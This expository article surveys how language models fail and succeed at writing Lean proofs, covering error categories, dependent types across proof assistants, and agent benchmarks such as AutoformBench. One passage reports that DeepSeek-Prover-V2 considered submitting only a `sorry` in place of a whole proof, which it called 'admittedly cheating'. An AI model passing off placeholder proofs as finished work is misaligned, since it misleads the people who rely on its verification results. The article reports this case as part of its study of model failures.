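The `rintro` tactic unpacks an object into its parts and names them. Here the parts are a number λ, a point w, two proofs that λ lies between 0 and 1, and a proof that w is in the set. Textbooks often use λ for such a number, but Lean reserves the symbol for writing functions, so the line fails to parse. Renaming the variable would remove this error, but another would probably occur a few lines later, where the model passes individual points to a lemma about one set containing another.

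Models sometimes choose the wrong tactic. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had established that the order of a group element divides 3 and isn't 1, and it needed to conclude that the order is 3. A lemma about the divisors of a prime would have been enough. The model instead called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, which can't finish the proof from this kind of divisibility fact.

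Yuan and colleagues found four patterns among the MathAdv failures: unsuitable tactics, invented names, incomplete proofs and repetition. They give no counts. In their example of repetition, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 kept applying `Eq.symm`, which swaps the two sides of an equation, so every second use undid the one before.

### Is an incomplete proof an encoding failure?

Invented library results and incomplete proofs were the main problems in MA-ProofBench. Pu and colleagues sampled failed proofs from three models and sorted them into invented or mismatched library results, incomplete proofs (those with a `sorry` or an unproved goal), type errors and syntax errors. The first two categories together accounted for 80 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's sampled failures on Level I and 78 on Level II, and for 82 and 62 of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's. Syntax errors were the rarest kind overall, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking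 had 37 on Level II. Type errors occurred at a fairly steady rate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three models in Lean, had 80 incomplete proofs on Level II. These could include many problems that Gemini couldn't solve in any language, because Pu and colleagues did not restrict their samples to attempts with a correct argument and did not grade Gemini's informal proofs. The 80 incomplete proofs are therefore not clear evidence of progress in Lean, with the model now getting names and syntax right and stopping only where the work is hard.

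Their example of an incomplete proof, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, is just as hard to classify. The theorem concerns a smooth function f of two variables whose partial derivatives are equal everywhere, with f(0, 0) = 0. The task is to find a continuous g such that f(x, y) = g(x, y)(x + y). This is the main part of the code, slightly shortened:

```lean
let g : ℝ × ℝ → ℝ := fun p =>
  if p.1 + p.2 = 0 then (fderiv ℝ f (0, 0)) (1, 1) / 2
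  else f p / (p.1 + p.2)
use g
constructor
· sorry  -- g is continuous
```

- `let g` defines g in two cases. Where x + y isn't zero, g is f divided by x + y. Where x + y = 0, division is impossible, so the model uses a value computed from the derivative of f at the origin.
- `use g` offers this function as the answer.
- `constructor` splits the goal in two: g is continuous, and the equation holds.
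- `sorry` replaces the proof that g is continuous.

The definition of g is correct. The proof relies on the fact that f depends only on x + y, because equal partial derivatives keep f constant along each line where x + y is fixed. It follows that f is zero wherever x + y = 0, as the equation requires, and that g is continuous. The code proves neither of these consequences. The `sorry` could mean that the model understood the idea but couldn't express it in Lean, or that it found the right formula by analogy with simpler problems and had no proof.

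A `sorry` can even replace an entire proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was asked to show that a group of eight elements is isomorphic to its automorphism group. It considered submitting only a `sorry`, which it described as "admittedly cheating".

Writing Lean can also expose a gap in an argument. DeepSeek-R1 was trying to prove that no group with 1,785 elements is simple. In prose, it counted the elements by their orders but left out those of composite order. When it began to write the count in Lean, it had to specify which elements it meant, and it found the omission and corrected the formula. A model that found such a gap but couldn't fill it might well leave a `sorry`, and that failure would be mathematical.

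The FATE counts are more informative here because an algebraist had already accepted the argument behind every attempt. A `sorry` in one of those proofs most likely marks a step that the prose explained, or one that the grader considered too routine to require, so it counts as an encoding failure.

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) uses finer categories. It separates proofs that contain a `sorry` from proofs that end with goals still open, and it has another category for proofs that continue after every goal is closed. This last kind of error must be an encoding error, because the theorem is already proved when it occurs, but an open goal may come from a bad tactic or a missing idea.

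The other categories can conceal mathematical mistakes too. Pu and colleagues' example of a type error, by a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, concerns signed measures, which assign positive or negative amounts to sets, much like electric charge. The total variation of such a measure counts all the charge as positive. The model claimed this:

```lean
have h₃ : ν₁.totalVariation B = |ν₁ B| := by
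```

The left side is the total variation of the set B, and the right side is the absolute value of B's net charge. In Mathlib the two sides have different types, so Lean reports a mismatch. But the equation would be false even if the types matched. If B contains charges of +1 and −1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. *LeanPRM* (2026) sorts errors by their mathematics, and this one would fit its class for claims that earlier steps don't support.

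The example of an invented name has a similar problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had to show that log|x| is harmonic on the plane without the origin. It wrote `HarmonicOn` instead of `HarmonicOnNhd`, which appeared in the theorem it had been given. It also put a `sorry` in place of the whole calculation, so fixing the name would have left nearly everything to prove.

Yuan and colleagues report an attempt by GPT-5.4 that fails in both ways. It concerns an element x of a cyclic group of order 15 for which exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal, and the model first tries to show that x³ = 1. In the case x³ = x⁵, it cancels to get x² = 1 and submits that as a proof of x³ = 1. The equation x² = 1 does follow, although Yuan and colleagues call it an incorrect derivation, but the model omits the next step, that x² = 1 and x¹⁵ = 1 together force x = 1. The first error Lean reports is instead about an argument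 passed to a lemma that doesn't take one. A count based on first errors would therefore classify this attempt as an encoding failure and miss the gap in the mathematics.

### What happens when every name is unfamiliar?

If models' main difficulty is remembering Mathlib's names, they should do well when the prompt contains every name they need. They should struggle with meaningless names if they rely on familiar ones to guess the next step. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested the second prediction with the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms.

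The test has 68 theorems. Each prompt contains the definitions, the theorems proved so far and the permitted tactics, so a model doesn't need Mathlib. Li scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems at five strengths, without changing the logic. The weakest changed about 2% of the characters, and the strongest turned every name into a random string, so `add_comm` might become `xQ3v_h8`. Each model attempted every theorem five times with the original names and five times at each strength, without feedback from Lean.

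GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change in accuracy, although all five models took longer to answer. GPT-5's result was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.086), and a test with only 68 theorems could miss a modest decline. Li attributes the lower accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude to pattern matching on familiar words. Copying errors may also have contributed, since a long random string is easy to copy wrongly and one wrong character ruins a proof.

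DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the two models whose FATE proofs were full of Mathlib errors, don't seem to need familiar names to use a theorem correctly when its statement is in the prompt. Many of their FATE errors therefore more plausibly come from faulty recall of a very large library than from an inability to reason formally. But the exercises concern only natural numbers and need only a few simple tactics, so they hardly test the other skills that FATE requires. Li also supplied the earlier theorems in every version, so the experiment can't measure how much supplying them helps.

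Results on larger projects are less encouraging. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on proofs from software verification and gave it chances to repair its attempts. It received either a curated selection of the project's code or the full repository. In both cases, an unknown name was the first error in about 49% of the theorems it failed to prove. These projects are much bigger than the Natural Number Game, and finding the right lemma in a long prompt may be nearly as hard as remembering it.

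## How much of the difficulty comes from dependent types?

Dependent types account for some of the difficulty models have in encoding correct arguments in Lean, but comparisons between proof assistants suggest that libraries and automation matter more. Lean rejects some expressions that any mathematician would accept, purely because of their types, and dependent types cause errors that have no counterpart on paper. However, many type errors in failed proofs could also occur in a proof assistant without dependent types.

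A type limits what can go where. A function that expects a natural number will not take a list. In simple type theory, which Isabelle/HOL (the main version of Isabelle) uses, types can be things like "list of natural numbers" or "function from reals to reals", but no type mentions a particular number. Lean's dependent types can. For example, `Vector ℕ 3` is the type of lists of exactly three natural numbers, and `Vector ℕ n` is the type of lists of length n, where n can be a variable. (Lean stores these lists as arrays, which makes no difference here.)

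Dependent types let Lean catch a mistake such as adding a list of length 3 entry by entry to one of length 4, just by comparing types. But comparing types then involves comparing numbers, and Lean can't always determine that two numbers are equal.

### Why 0 + n causes trouble and n + 0 doesn't

Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

To compute a sum, Lean checks the number on the right. If it is 0, the first rule applies, and if it is one more than some m, the second rule applies. So Lean can simplify n + 0 to n even when n is a variable. It can't simplify 0 + n, because the variable is now on the right and neither rule applies.

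```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl
example (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := rfl  -- error
example (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := Nat.zero_add n
```

- `rfl` is the proof that something equals itself. It works on the first line because both sides compute to n.
- On the second line it fails, because 0 + n and n are different expressions that Lean can't simplify any further.
- The third line cites a library theorem, whose proof uses induction. The equation holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 by the first rule. If it holds for m, then 0 + (m + 1) = (0 + m) + 1 = m + 1, so it holds for m + 1 too.

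Equality by computation (also called definitional equality) is what the first line uses, while the third line has a proved equality. On paper nobody distinguishes them. In Lean the difference matters most inside a type:

```lean
def right_zero (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ (n + 0)) : Vector ℕ n := v
def left_zero (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ (0 + n)) : Vector ℕ n := v  -- error
```

Each function takes a list v and returns it unchanged. Lean accepts `right_zero` and rejects `left_zero` with a message like this:

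```
Type mismatch
  v
has type
  Vector ℕ (0 + n)
but is expected to have type
  Vector ℕ n
```

The repair is a cast, which uses a proof that two lengths are equal to move a list from one type to the other:

```lean
def left_zero (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ (0 + n)) : Vector ℕ n :=
  v.cast (Nat.zero_add n)
```

Lists of length 0 + n come up naturally. Joining lists of lengths m and n gives a list of length m + n, so joining the empty list to a list v of length n gives one of length 0 + n. Even stating that this leaves v unchanged requires a cast, because the two sides of the equation have different types. Later proofs that use the statement then have to deal with the cast, usually by citing lemmas that show casting doesn't change the entries.

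Which side needs a proof depends on how addition is defined, and that choice is arbitrary. Rocq also has dependent types, but its standard definition of addition is recursive in the left number, so 0 + n computes to n, while n + 0 = n needs a proof. The problem doesn't arise with actual numbers. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) gives the example of 0 + 0, which Rocq computes to 0.

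Lean compares types by computation alone and leaves the user to supply other equations through casts, an approach type theorists call intensional. If Lean could use every equation that someone has proved, checking a type could require finding a proof of any difficulty, and the checker might never finish.

A Lean user can often avoid this difficulty by taking an ordinary list and adding a separate assumption that its length is n. The length then no longer appears in the type, so 0 + n = n is an ordinary equation. An Isabelle user would normally do the same.

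### Type errors that simpler systems share

Natural numbers and real numbers have different types in Lean, so the natural number 2 and the real number 2 are different objects. Lean can often insert the conversion, called a coercion, by itself. It will not treat an equation between natural numbers as one between reals:

```lean
example (a b c : ℕ) (h : a + b = c) : (a : ℝ) + b = c := by
  exact_mod_cast h
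```

If the assumption `h` is a + b = c in the natural numbers and the goal is the same equation in the reals, `exact h` fails. The tactic `exact_mod_cast` first moves the coercions so that the two equations match. Isabelle has no dependent types but also needs conversions between its separate types for natural and real numbers, so dependent types don't cause this difficulty. A system based on set theory can avoid the issue by making the natural numbers a subset of the reals.

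Measure theory adds another number system, the extended non-negative reals, which include ∞. Mathlib uses them for the size of a set because some sets, such as the whole real line, have infinite size. In one MA-ProofBench theorem, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the integral of |f| over E is less than ε whenever μ(E), the size of E, is less than δ. On paper, ε and δ are both positive numbers, but in Lean ε is compared with a real number and δ with an extended non-negative real.

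Converting between these systems is easy to get wrong. Mathlib's `toReal` turns an extended number into a real one and sends ∞ to 0. If a = ∞ and b = 1, then `(a + b).toReal` is 0 but `a.toReal + b.toReal` is 1, so the lemma that splits the sum requires both numbers to be finite. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false claim about total variation, described in the previous section, also had an extended non-negative real on one side and a real on the other. Isabelle, too, has a separate type for extended non-negative reals.

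Lean uses type classes to find algebraic structure automatically. If x and y belong to a type G, Lean can interpret `x * y` only after finding a multiplication on G. The assumption `[CommGroup G]` provides one, along with the fact that it is commutative. A model might express "G is a group, and it is commutative" by assuming both `[Group G]` and `[CommGroup G]`. But each assumption provides its own multiplication, so G has two unrelated ones, both written `*`, and a lemma about one doesn't apply to the other. Isabelle also has type classes, in a more limited form.

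Subtypes are closer to real dependent types. The positive reals form the subtype `{x : ℝ // 0 < x}`, and each of its elements is a number packaged with a proof that it is positive. A function on this type can't take a real number r, even if r > 0 is assumed. Its argument must be the pair `⟨r, hr⟩`, where `hr` is the proof. When the condition mentions a variable, the subtype is a dependent type, as with `Fin n`, the type of natural numbers below n. The 2 in `Fin 3` and the 2 in `Fin 4` are different objects, and a proof by induction on n often has to convert between such types.

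People who write formal statements often avoid subtypes, as Pu and colleagues did throughout MA-ProofBench. When a function makes sense only on part of a space, they define it on the whole space and restrict the theorem to that part. This avoids frequent coercions and lets provers use Mathlib's general theorems directly.

### Conventions that only look like type problems

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, which is awkward for division by zero. One solution would be to make division take a proof that the denominator isn't zero. That would be a good use of dependent types, but every fraction would then carry a proof around. Lean and Mathlib instead assign harmless values to meaningless expressions:

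- 1 / 0 = 0.
- 1 − 2 = 0 in the natural numbers.
- log(−2) = log 2, because the real logarithm ignores the sign of its input.

These conventions can make ordinary algebraic identities false. For natural numbers, (a − b) + b = a fails when a = 1 and b = 2, since the left side is 0 + 2. A model that uses this step without showing that b ≤ a will get an error caused by a library convention that exists to keep proofs out of the types. Isabelle has the same conventions for subtraction and division by zero.

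James Hanson's collection *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* contains 14 strange theorems that Lean accepts. One gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where the function has no finite value. In another, the third coordinate of a certain rational number is a bijection. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator and some proofs, and the third coordinate is the proof that the denominator isn't zero. That proof is a function from proofs of "the denominator is 0" to proofs of a contradiction. Both types are empty, so the function is trivially a bijection.

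Hanson attributes the first ten theorems to particular definitions in Mathlib. Theorem 11 follows from the way type theory treats propositions, and two others come from the design of Lean. In one, Lean can prove a = b and b = c for three carefully built objects, but rejects the statement a = c because a and c have different types. That can't happen in Rocq or Agda, although both have dependent types.

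Yuan and colleagues used Hanson's theorems to test whether models can predict what Lean accepts. They asked four models, in separate conversations, whether each piece of code compiles and what it means. They graded the explanations by hand from 0 to 2.

| Model | Predicted correctly that the code compiles | Average score for explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.89 |
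| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4% | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 1.51 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always identified the trick behind a theorem and nearly always predicted that Lean would reject the theorem, so working out what code means is a different skill from predicting whether it compiles.

We can't learn much about ordinary type errors from this test, though. All the code in it compiles, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The models were too pessimistic about code that looks like nonsense, whereas a model writing a proof makes the opposite mistake when it produces sensible-looking code that Lean rejects. If the test drew evenly on Hanson's collection, most of the questions were about Mathlib's definitions rather than dependent types as such.

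### Can mathematicians do without dependent types?

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, chose Lean partly because of its dependent types. In a talk quoted in *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020), he argued that mathematicians use dependent types without knowing it.

A sheaf of modules, for example, attaches a module to every open set of a space. If each module is a type, that type depends on the open set. One participant in the mailing-list thread *Why dependent type theory?* argued that Isabelle's workarounds would fail here, because they would not let type classes put a module structure on the values of the sheaf. The same participant challenged Isabelle's users to define the Picard group of a scheme, a construction from algebraic geometry that multiplies sheaves together. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had defined it in any proof assistant.

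Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, worked on dependent types for years, and Isabelle's first version implemented a dependent type theory. In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025), he recalls that a sudden switch to intensional equality wrecked most of that work. He had already argued in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) that simple types are enough for serious mathematics, though he accepted that people can outgrow any formal system.

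His later project, ALEXANDRIA, tested this. Paulson expected the team to reach mathematics that Isabelle couldn't handle well, but reports that they "never hit any wall". They formalized Grothendieck schemes, the basic spaces of modern algebraic geometry, which carry sheaves. Two members also gave the first formal proof in any system that every field has an algebraically closed extension. Paulson recalls only a couple of proofs that needed stronger axioms. He writes that people then stopped saying mathematics requires dependent types and began saying, without ever demonstrating it, that dependent types make proofs nicer.

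The schemes are good evidence against the claim that whole areas of mathematics can't be formalized without dependent types, but they don't show that simple types are as convenient. In *Poor man's dependent types for Isabelle/HOL*, Unruh finds that working without dependent types often makes things easier but sometimes leads to dead ends. One example is the statement that for every prime p there is a field of size p. If fields are represented as types, this statement needs a type that depends on p, which Isabelle doesn't have. The usual workaround is to represent the field as a set, but then library theorems about types don't apply directly.

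Paulson also mentions complaints about Lean's speed and cases where dependent types clashed with intensional equality. Several people have told him that the secret of dependent types is knowing when not to use them. A language model has to learn this too, because putting a length into a type where an ordinary assumption would do creates extra work. But the debate is mostly about what human experts can express, so we can't infer from it how much better a language model would do without dependent types.

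### What happens in other proof assistants?

A clean test would give one model the same theorems in Lean and in a system with simpler types, with equally good libraries and automation, and the same amount of training data for each system. None of the comparisons here is close to meeting those conditions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns that success rates in different proof assistants also depend on the library, the available automation, the interface and the computing budget, so they don't reflect differences between models alone. These factors also prevent the rates from isolating the effect of the type theory.

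PutnamBench seems well suited to this question because it isn't limited to Lean, but recent work has concentrated on the Lean versions. For example, *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song et al., 2025) tested only the 644 Lean versions out of the benchmark's 1,709 formal statements.

The same paper describes an apparent disadvantage of Lean in results from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a method built for Isabelle. A model drafts an informal proof and turns it into a formal outline, and automated tools fill in the steps. When two other groups rebuilt the method in Lean, their versions solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, which was less than the original solved.

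Cao and colleagues blame the automation. The Isabelle version used Sledgehammer, which picks relevant facts from the library, sends them to outside theorem provers, and turns their answers into Isabelle proofs. The Lean versions relied on `aesop`, a more limited search tactic. With newer models and a stronger search procedure, they raised the score in Lean to 80.7%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they made up to 1,024 attempts per problem and the models had improved a lot. But the method worked in Lean even with dependent types.

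Dependent types may have contributed indirectly by making such automation harder to build. Tools like Sledgehammer, known as hammers, have to translate a problem into the simpler logic of an outside prover. According to *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025), researchers had built hammers for Isabelle, HOL, Mizar, Metamath and Rocq, among others, but not for Lean. Of the systems it lists, only Rocq has dependent types, and its hammer shows that they don't rule the approach out.

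Two experiments formalized the same topology textbook in proof assistants that lack dependent types. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a ChatGPT agent formalizing Munkres's *Topology* in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) repeats the task in Isabelle with ChatGPT and Claude agents. The Isabelle project proved all 806 of its results in 24 active days, while the Megalodon project produced about 130,000 lines in two weeks but still had significant gaps. If dependent types were the main obstacle, the two projects should have gone about equally smoothly. The table compares proof lengths in lines.

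| Theorem | Isabelle, main proof only | Isabelle, whole section | Megalodon, main proof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urysohn lemma | 287 | 3,126 | 2,964 |
| Urysohn metrization theorem | 1,196 | 3,373 | 2,174 |
| Tietze extension theorem | 324 | 3,597 | 10,369 |

The whole-section figures are fairer to Megalodon because they include supporting lemmas and definitions, and the Megalodon agent put much of that material inside the main proof. On that measure, only the Tietze theorem is shorter in Isabelle. Bryant and colleagues credit Isabelle's larger library and Sledgehammer for its shorter formalization and fewer gaps. The projects also differed in models and running times, and the Megalodon version included exercises.

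Isabelle had problems of its own. The agent repeatedly called general-purpose tactics that searched for minutes without success, and a person had to correct its behavior 59 times. It also defined a topology on a set X without requiring the open sets to be subsets of X, so {1} could be an open set in the space {0}. Lean's types would have prevented this, because an open set in a space X has type `Set X` and can contain only elements of X.

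The agent chose to represent spaces as sets and rebuild much of the theory instead of using Isabelle's existing topology library, which allows only one topology per type. In a separate project, Paulson had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the Urysohn metrization theorem using that library. The proof took 275 lines, less than a quarter of the 1,196 above. Both projects used the same logic, so most of the difference in length came from the library.

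Mizar is another system based on set theory. In *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), models translated theorems into Lean to create training data, and 88.4% of the results compiled for theorems from Lean libraries, compared with 24.1% for theorems from Mizar's. These figures don't show whether writing Mizar is easier than writing Lean, because both sets of translations were into Lean. The translations also came from different models. Claude Opus 5 handled the Lean-library theorems, many of which it had probably seen in Lean during training, and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled the Mizar ones.

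Jana and colleagues also gave models 771 theorems, mostly from Mizar, to state and prove in Lean without running Lean. Within four attempts, Claude Opus 5 produced a file that Lean accepted for 89.4% of the theorems, compared with 4.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An accepted file could contain a `sorry` or state the wrong theorem, and only 23% of Claude's files both compiled and stated the right theorem. Even so, a strong model can evidently satisfy Lean's type checker much of the time without feedback.

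Results also differ between systems that both have dependent types. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet agent the same tools in Rocq and in Lean. In Rocq the tools made a difference, but on 60 PutnamBench problems in Lean, the agent was no more accurate with them than with the compiler alone. One possible reason is that many Lean solutions to PutnamBench are on GitHub, and the model may have seen them in training.

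A more direct test keeps Lean and its type system fixed and varies the lemmas a prover is given. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested small specialized provers on classical theorems, stated both alone and with the earlier results that a known proof uses added as assumptions. With 64 attempts per theorem, the added assumptions raised the score of the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 5.3% to 26.3% and that of Goedel-Prover-V2 from 5.3% to 12.3%. Kimina-Prover gained less than two points, and the older Goedel-Prover-SFT gained nothing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 still had to satisfy the same type checker, so missing lemmas must have held it back on many of these theorems. Some of the gain may come from help with the mathematics, because the right lemmas also reveal much of the argument.

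## How much of the gap closes when a model can run Lean?

Running Lean closes a large part of the gap for strong models from the second half of 2026. Arnal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 230 theorems from advanced textbooks and courses, along with their informal proofs. It proved 2.6% of them in a single attempt without tools, and 70.9% when it could run Lean, read the errors and revise. Older models and agents with small budgets gain much less from Lean. Agents tend to struggle most with theorems that need a lot of supporting theory that Mathlib lacks.

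### One proof over three rounds

An agent works in much the same cycle as a human Lean user. It writes a proof, looks at the errors or remaining goals, searches the library for whatever is missing, edits the proof and checks it again. The agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) have three main tools. One lists the errors and warnings in a file, another shows the proof state at a given line and column, and the third searches Mathlib.

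Other systems put all the information for a revision into the prompt. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), each revision prompt contains the last failed proof, Lean's error messages and relevant search results. It also includes instructions to fix early syntax errors first, since they can cause later ones, and to keep the parts of the proof that make sense.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) prints a failed proof that makes a good first round. The theorem is that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20 for every natural number n. The key fact is that 4^(n+1) always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. This is true of 4 itself, and multiplying by 4 turns a remainder of 4 into 16, which again leaves 4. Adding 20 then gives a remainder of 24, which is a multiple of 12. The model's code follows this argument. Here are the two parts that matter, with added comments that mark where Lean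 objects:

```lean
have h5 : 4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 = 4 := by
  induction (n + 1) with  -- the exponent can now be 0
  | zero => simp  -- Lean objects: False is left to prove
  -- (second case omitted)
-- (lines omitted)
have h7 : (4 ^ (n + 1) + 20) % 12 = 0 := by  -- now add the 20
  simp [Nat.add_mod, h2, h6]  -- Lean objects: the goal is still open
```

- `h5` is the key fact. The symbol `%` gives the remainder.
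- `induction (n + 1)` starts an induction on the exponent. Lean replaces n + 1 with an arbitrary natural number, so the first case is 4^0 % 12 = 4. This is false, because 4^0 is 1, and `simp` reduces it to `False`.
- `h7` is the final sum. It relies on `h2`, that 4^(n+1) and 4 are congruent modulo 12, and on `h6`, that 20 leaves a remainder of 8. `simp` uses `h6`, but it can't use `h2` to replace the remainder of 4^(n+1) with 4, because `h2` is a congruence and not an equation between remainders.

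The first error shows that the assumptions contain no contradiction, so no tactic can prove `False`, and the model has to change the induction. If it uses induction on n instead, the first case becomes 4^(0+1) % 12 = 4, which is true. In the omitted case, Lean also reported a redundant step, which the model can delete.

A second round would then leave only the error in `h7`, where Lean displays the goal `(4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 % 12 + 8 % 12) % 12 = 0`. The 8 is there, but the power of 4 hasn't turned into a 4. In a third round, the model could drop the congruence and work with the equation directly:

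```lean
theorem induction_12dvd4expnp1p20 (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ 4 ^ (n + 1) + 20 := by
  have h : 4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 = 4 := by
    induction n with
    | zero => norm_num
    | succ m ih =>
      rw [pow_succ]
      omega
  omega
```

- `norm_num` computes the first case.
- `rw [pow_succ]` splits off one factor of 4 in the second case, and `omega` finishes it with `ih`, the assumption that the fact holds for m.
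- The last `omega` adds 20 and concludes that 12 divides the sum.

The informal argument is the same in all three rounds, but a single-attempt test would score the first version as zero.

### Nine agents on 341 theorems

The best evidence on what agents can do with this cycle comes from AutoformBench, which Arnal and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources, mostly MIT course notes, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability. The researchers chose theorems that Mathlib doesn't directly cover but has enough groundwork for an agent to make progress on. Human experts wrote and checked the formal statements, so the scores don't depend on how well agents formalize statements. Of the tasks, 230 require a single proof and 111 require several, all of which the agent must complete.

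With a budget of up to $200 per task, a long run can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When that happened, the model wrote a summary to replace the conversation and continued with its files intact. If an agent gave up before spending 10% of its budget, the program normally prompted it to keep working. The table shows how much these two rules contributed.

| Model | Solved (of 341) | Solved within the first context window | Solved before first giving up |
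|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 200 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 176 | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 79 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 106 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 82% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved fewer than a quarter within its first context window but more than half in the end, so a test limited to one window would have made it look much weaker.

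The same tasks tended to be hard for all the models. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. Astra solved 66 that no other model solved, and it missed only one that another model solved. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models specialize in different fields, although tasks from some sources were much harder than others. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves.

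A model may be able to solve a task it has failed. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs reached the spending limit. In the rest, the model stopped before then. Claude Opus 5 solved 211 tasks when Arnal and colleagues ran it in their own program and 218 when they ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 218 included 20 tasks it had failed in their program. In 18 of those, it had followed the same mathematical approach both times but had stopped too early the first time.

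### Which tools matter?

The single-attempt scores at the start of this section come from the 230 tasks that ask for one proof. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of them without tools and 163 with the full set-up, while Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 3 to 148. The few successes without tools were on easy tasks. All nine models solved every one of them as agents, and Sol needed a median of 19 turns for its six, compared with 102 for its typical success. (A turn is one response from the model plus the tool calls it makes.)

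The prompt included an informal proof, so the model had a correct argument for every task. In the formula F = I·E + (1 − I)·R from the first section, I is therefore close to 1, and F is close to E, the rate at which the model encodes correct arguments. For Sol, that rate was 2.6% in one blind attempt and 70.9% with the full set-up.

But an agent has other advantages besides Lean. It can write far more text, save partial work in files and try several approaches. To separate these effects, Arnal and colleagues kept the agent and its $200 budget but took away individual tools on a panel of 72 tasks:

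| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol (of 72) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| All except Loogle, the library search | 44 | 35 |
| All except the scratchpad for running pieces of Lean | 45 | 36 |
| All except the command that builds the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| Loogle and files, but no way to run Lean | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Without Lean, the agents could still draft, reread and revise for up to $200 per task, but they solved almost nothing, so extra text and time alone don't explain the improvement. The scratchpad and the build command can partly replace each other. In 26 of the 72 tasks without the build command, Sol reconstructed it in the scratchpad.

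Losing Loogle made little difference, but agents switched to reading files. Sol's median number of file reads rose from about 7 to 55 per task without it, so the result doesn't mean that agents can do without searching the library. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reaches a similar ranking with a much simpler agent. Repeated revision contributed most to that agent's performance, and library search helped much less.

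### Weaker models and smaller budgets

Feedback alone helped much less in MathAdv. Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's errors to two models for up to three turns, with the same total budget as for separate attempts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.06% to 13.75% (from 29 theorems to 44), and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 5% to 7.5%.

Feedback can help when the mathematics is already familiar, as in one repaired proof that there are n! bijections from a set of n elements to itself. GPT-5.4 first tried a single line citing Mathlib's count of permutations, and Lean rejected it. Mathlib stores a permutation as a function packaged with its inverse, while the theorem counts functions that come with a proof of bijectivity. A mathematician would treat these as the same thing, but in Lean they are different types. With feedback, the model built an explicit correspondence between the two types and then used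 the same count.

Yuan and colleagues found that feedback helped most with local errors of syntax and typing. Once those were fixed, proofs often failed because of unproved goals, misapplied theorems or mismatched types. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, had ten minutes per problem and solved 14.1%. Most of its proofs were short, and only seven contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. OpenGauss, another agent using the same model, had at most five minutes and 20 turns and could only read and edit files. It solved 8.1%, less than the 10.6% that GPT-5.4 solved with 32 separate attempts.

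These limits are much tighter than AutoformBench's, where Sol's successful attempts at the single-proof tasks typically took about 100 turns. This probably explains part of the difference in gains. GPT-5.4 is also an older model than Sol, so the MathAdv results can't show how much a larger budget would have helped GPT-5.4.

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more time, but the first scores were still modest. It tested 13 models on 200 graduate and advanced undergraduate problems. The agents received each theorem in prose and in Lean, without an informal proof, and had 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit an answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5%.

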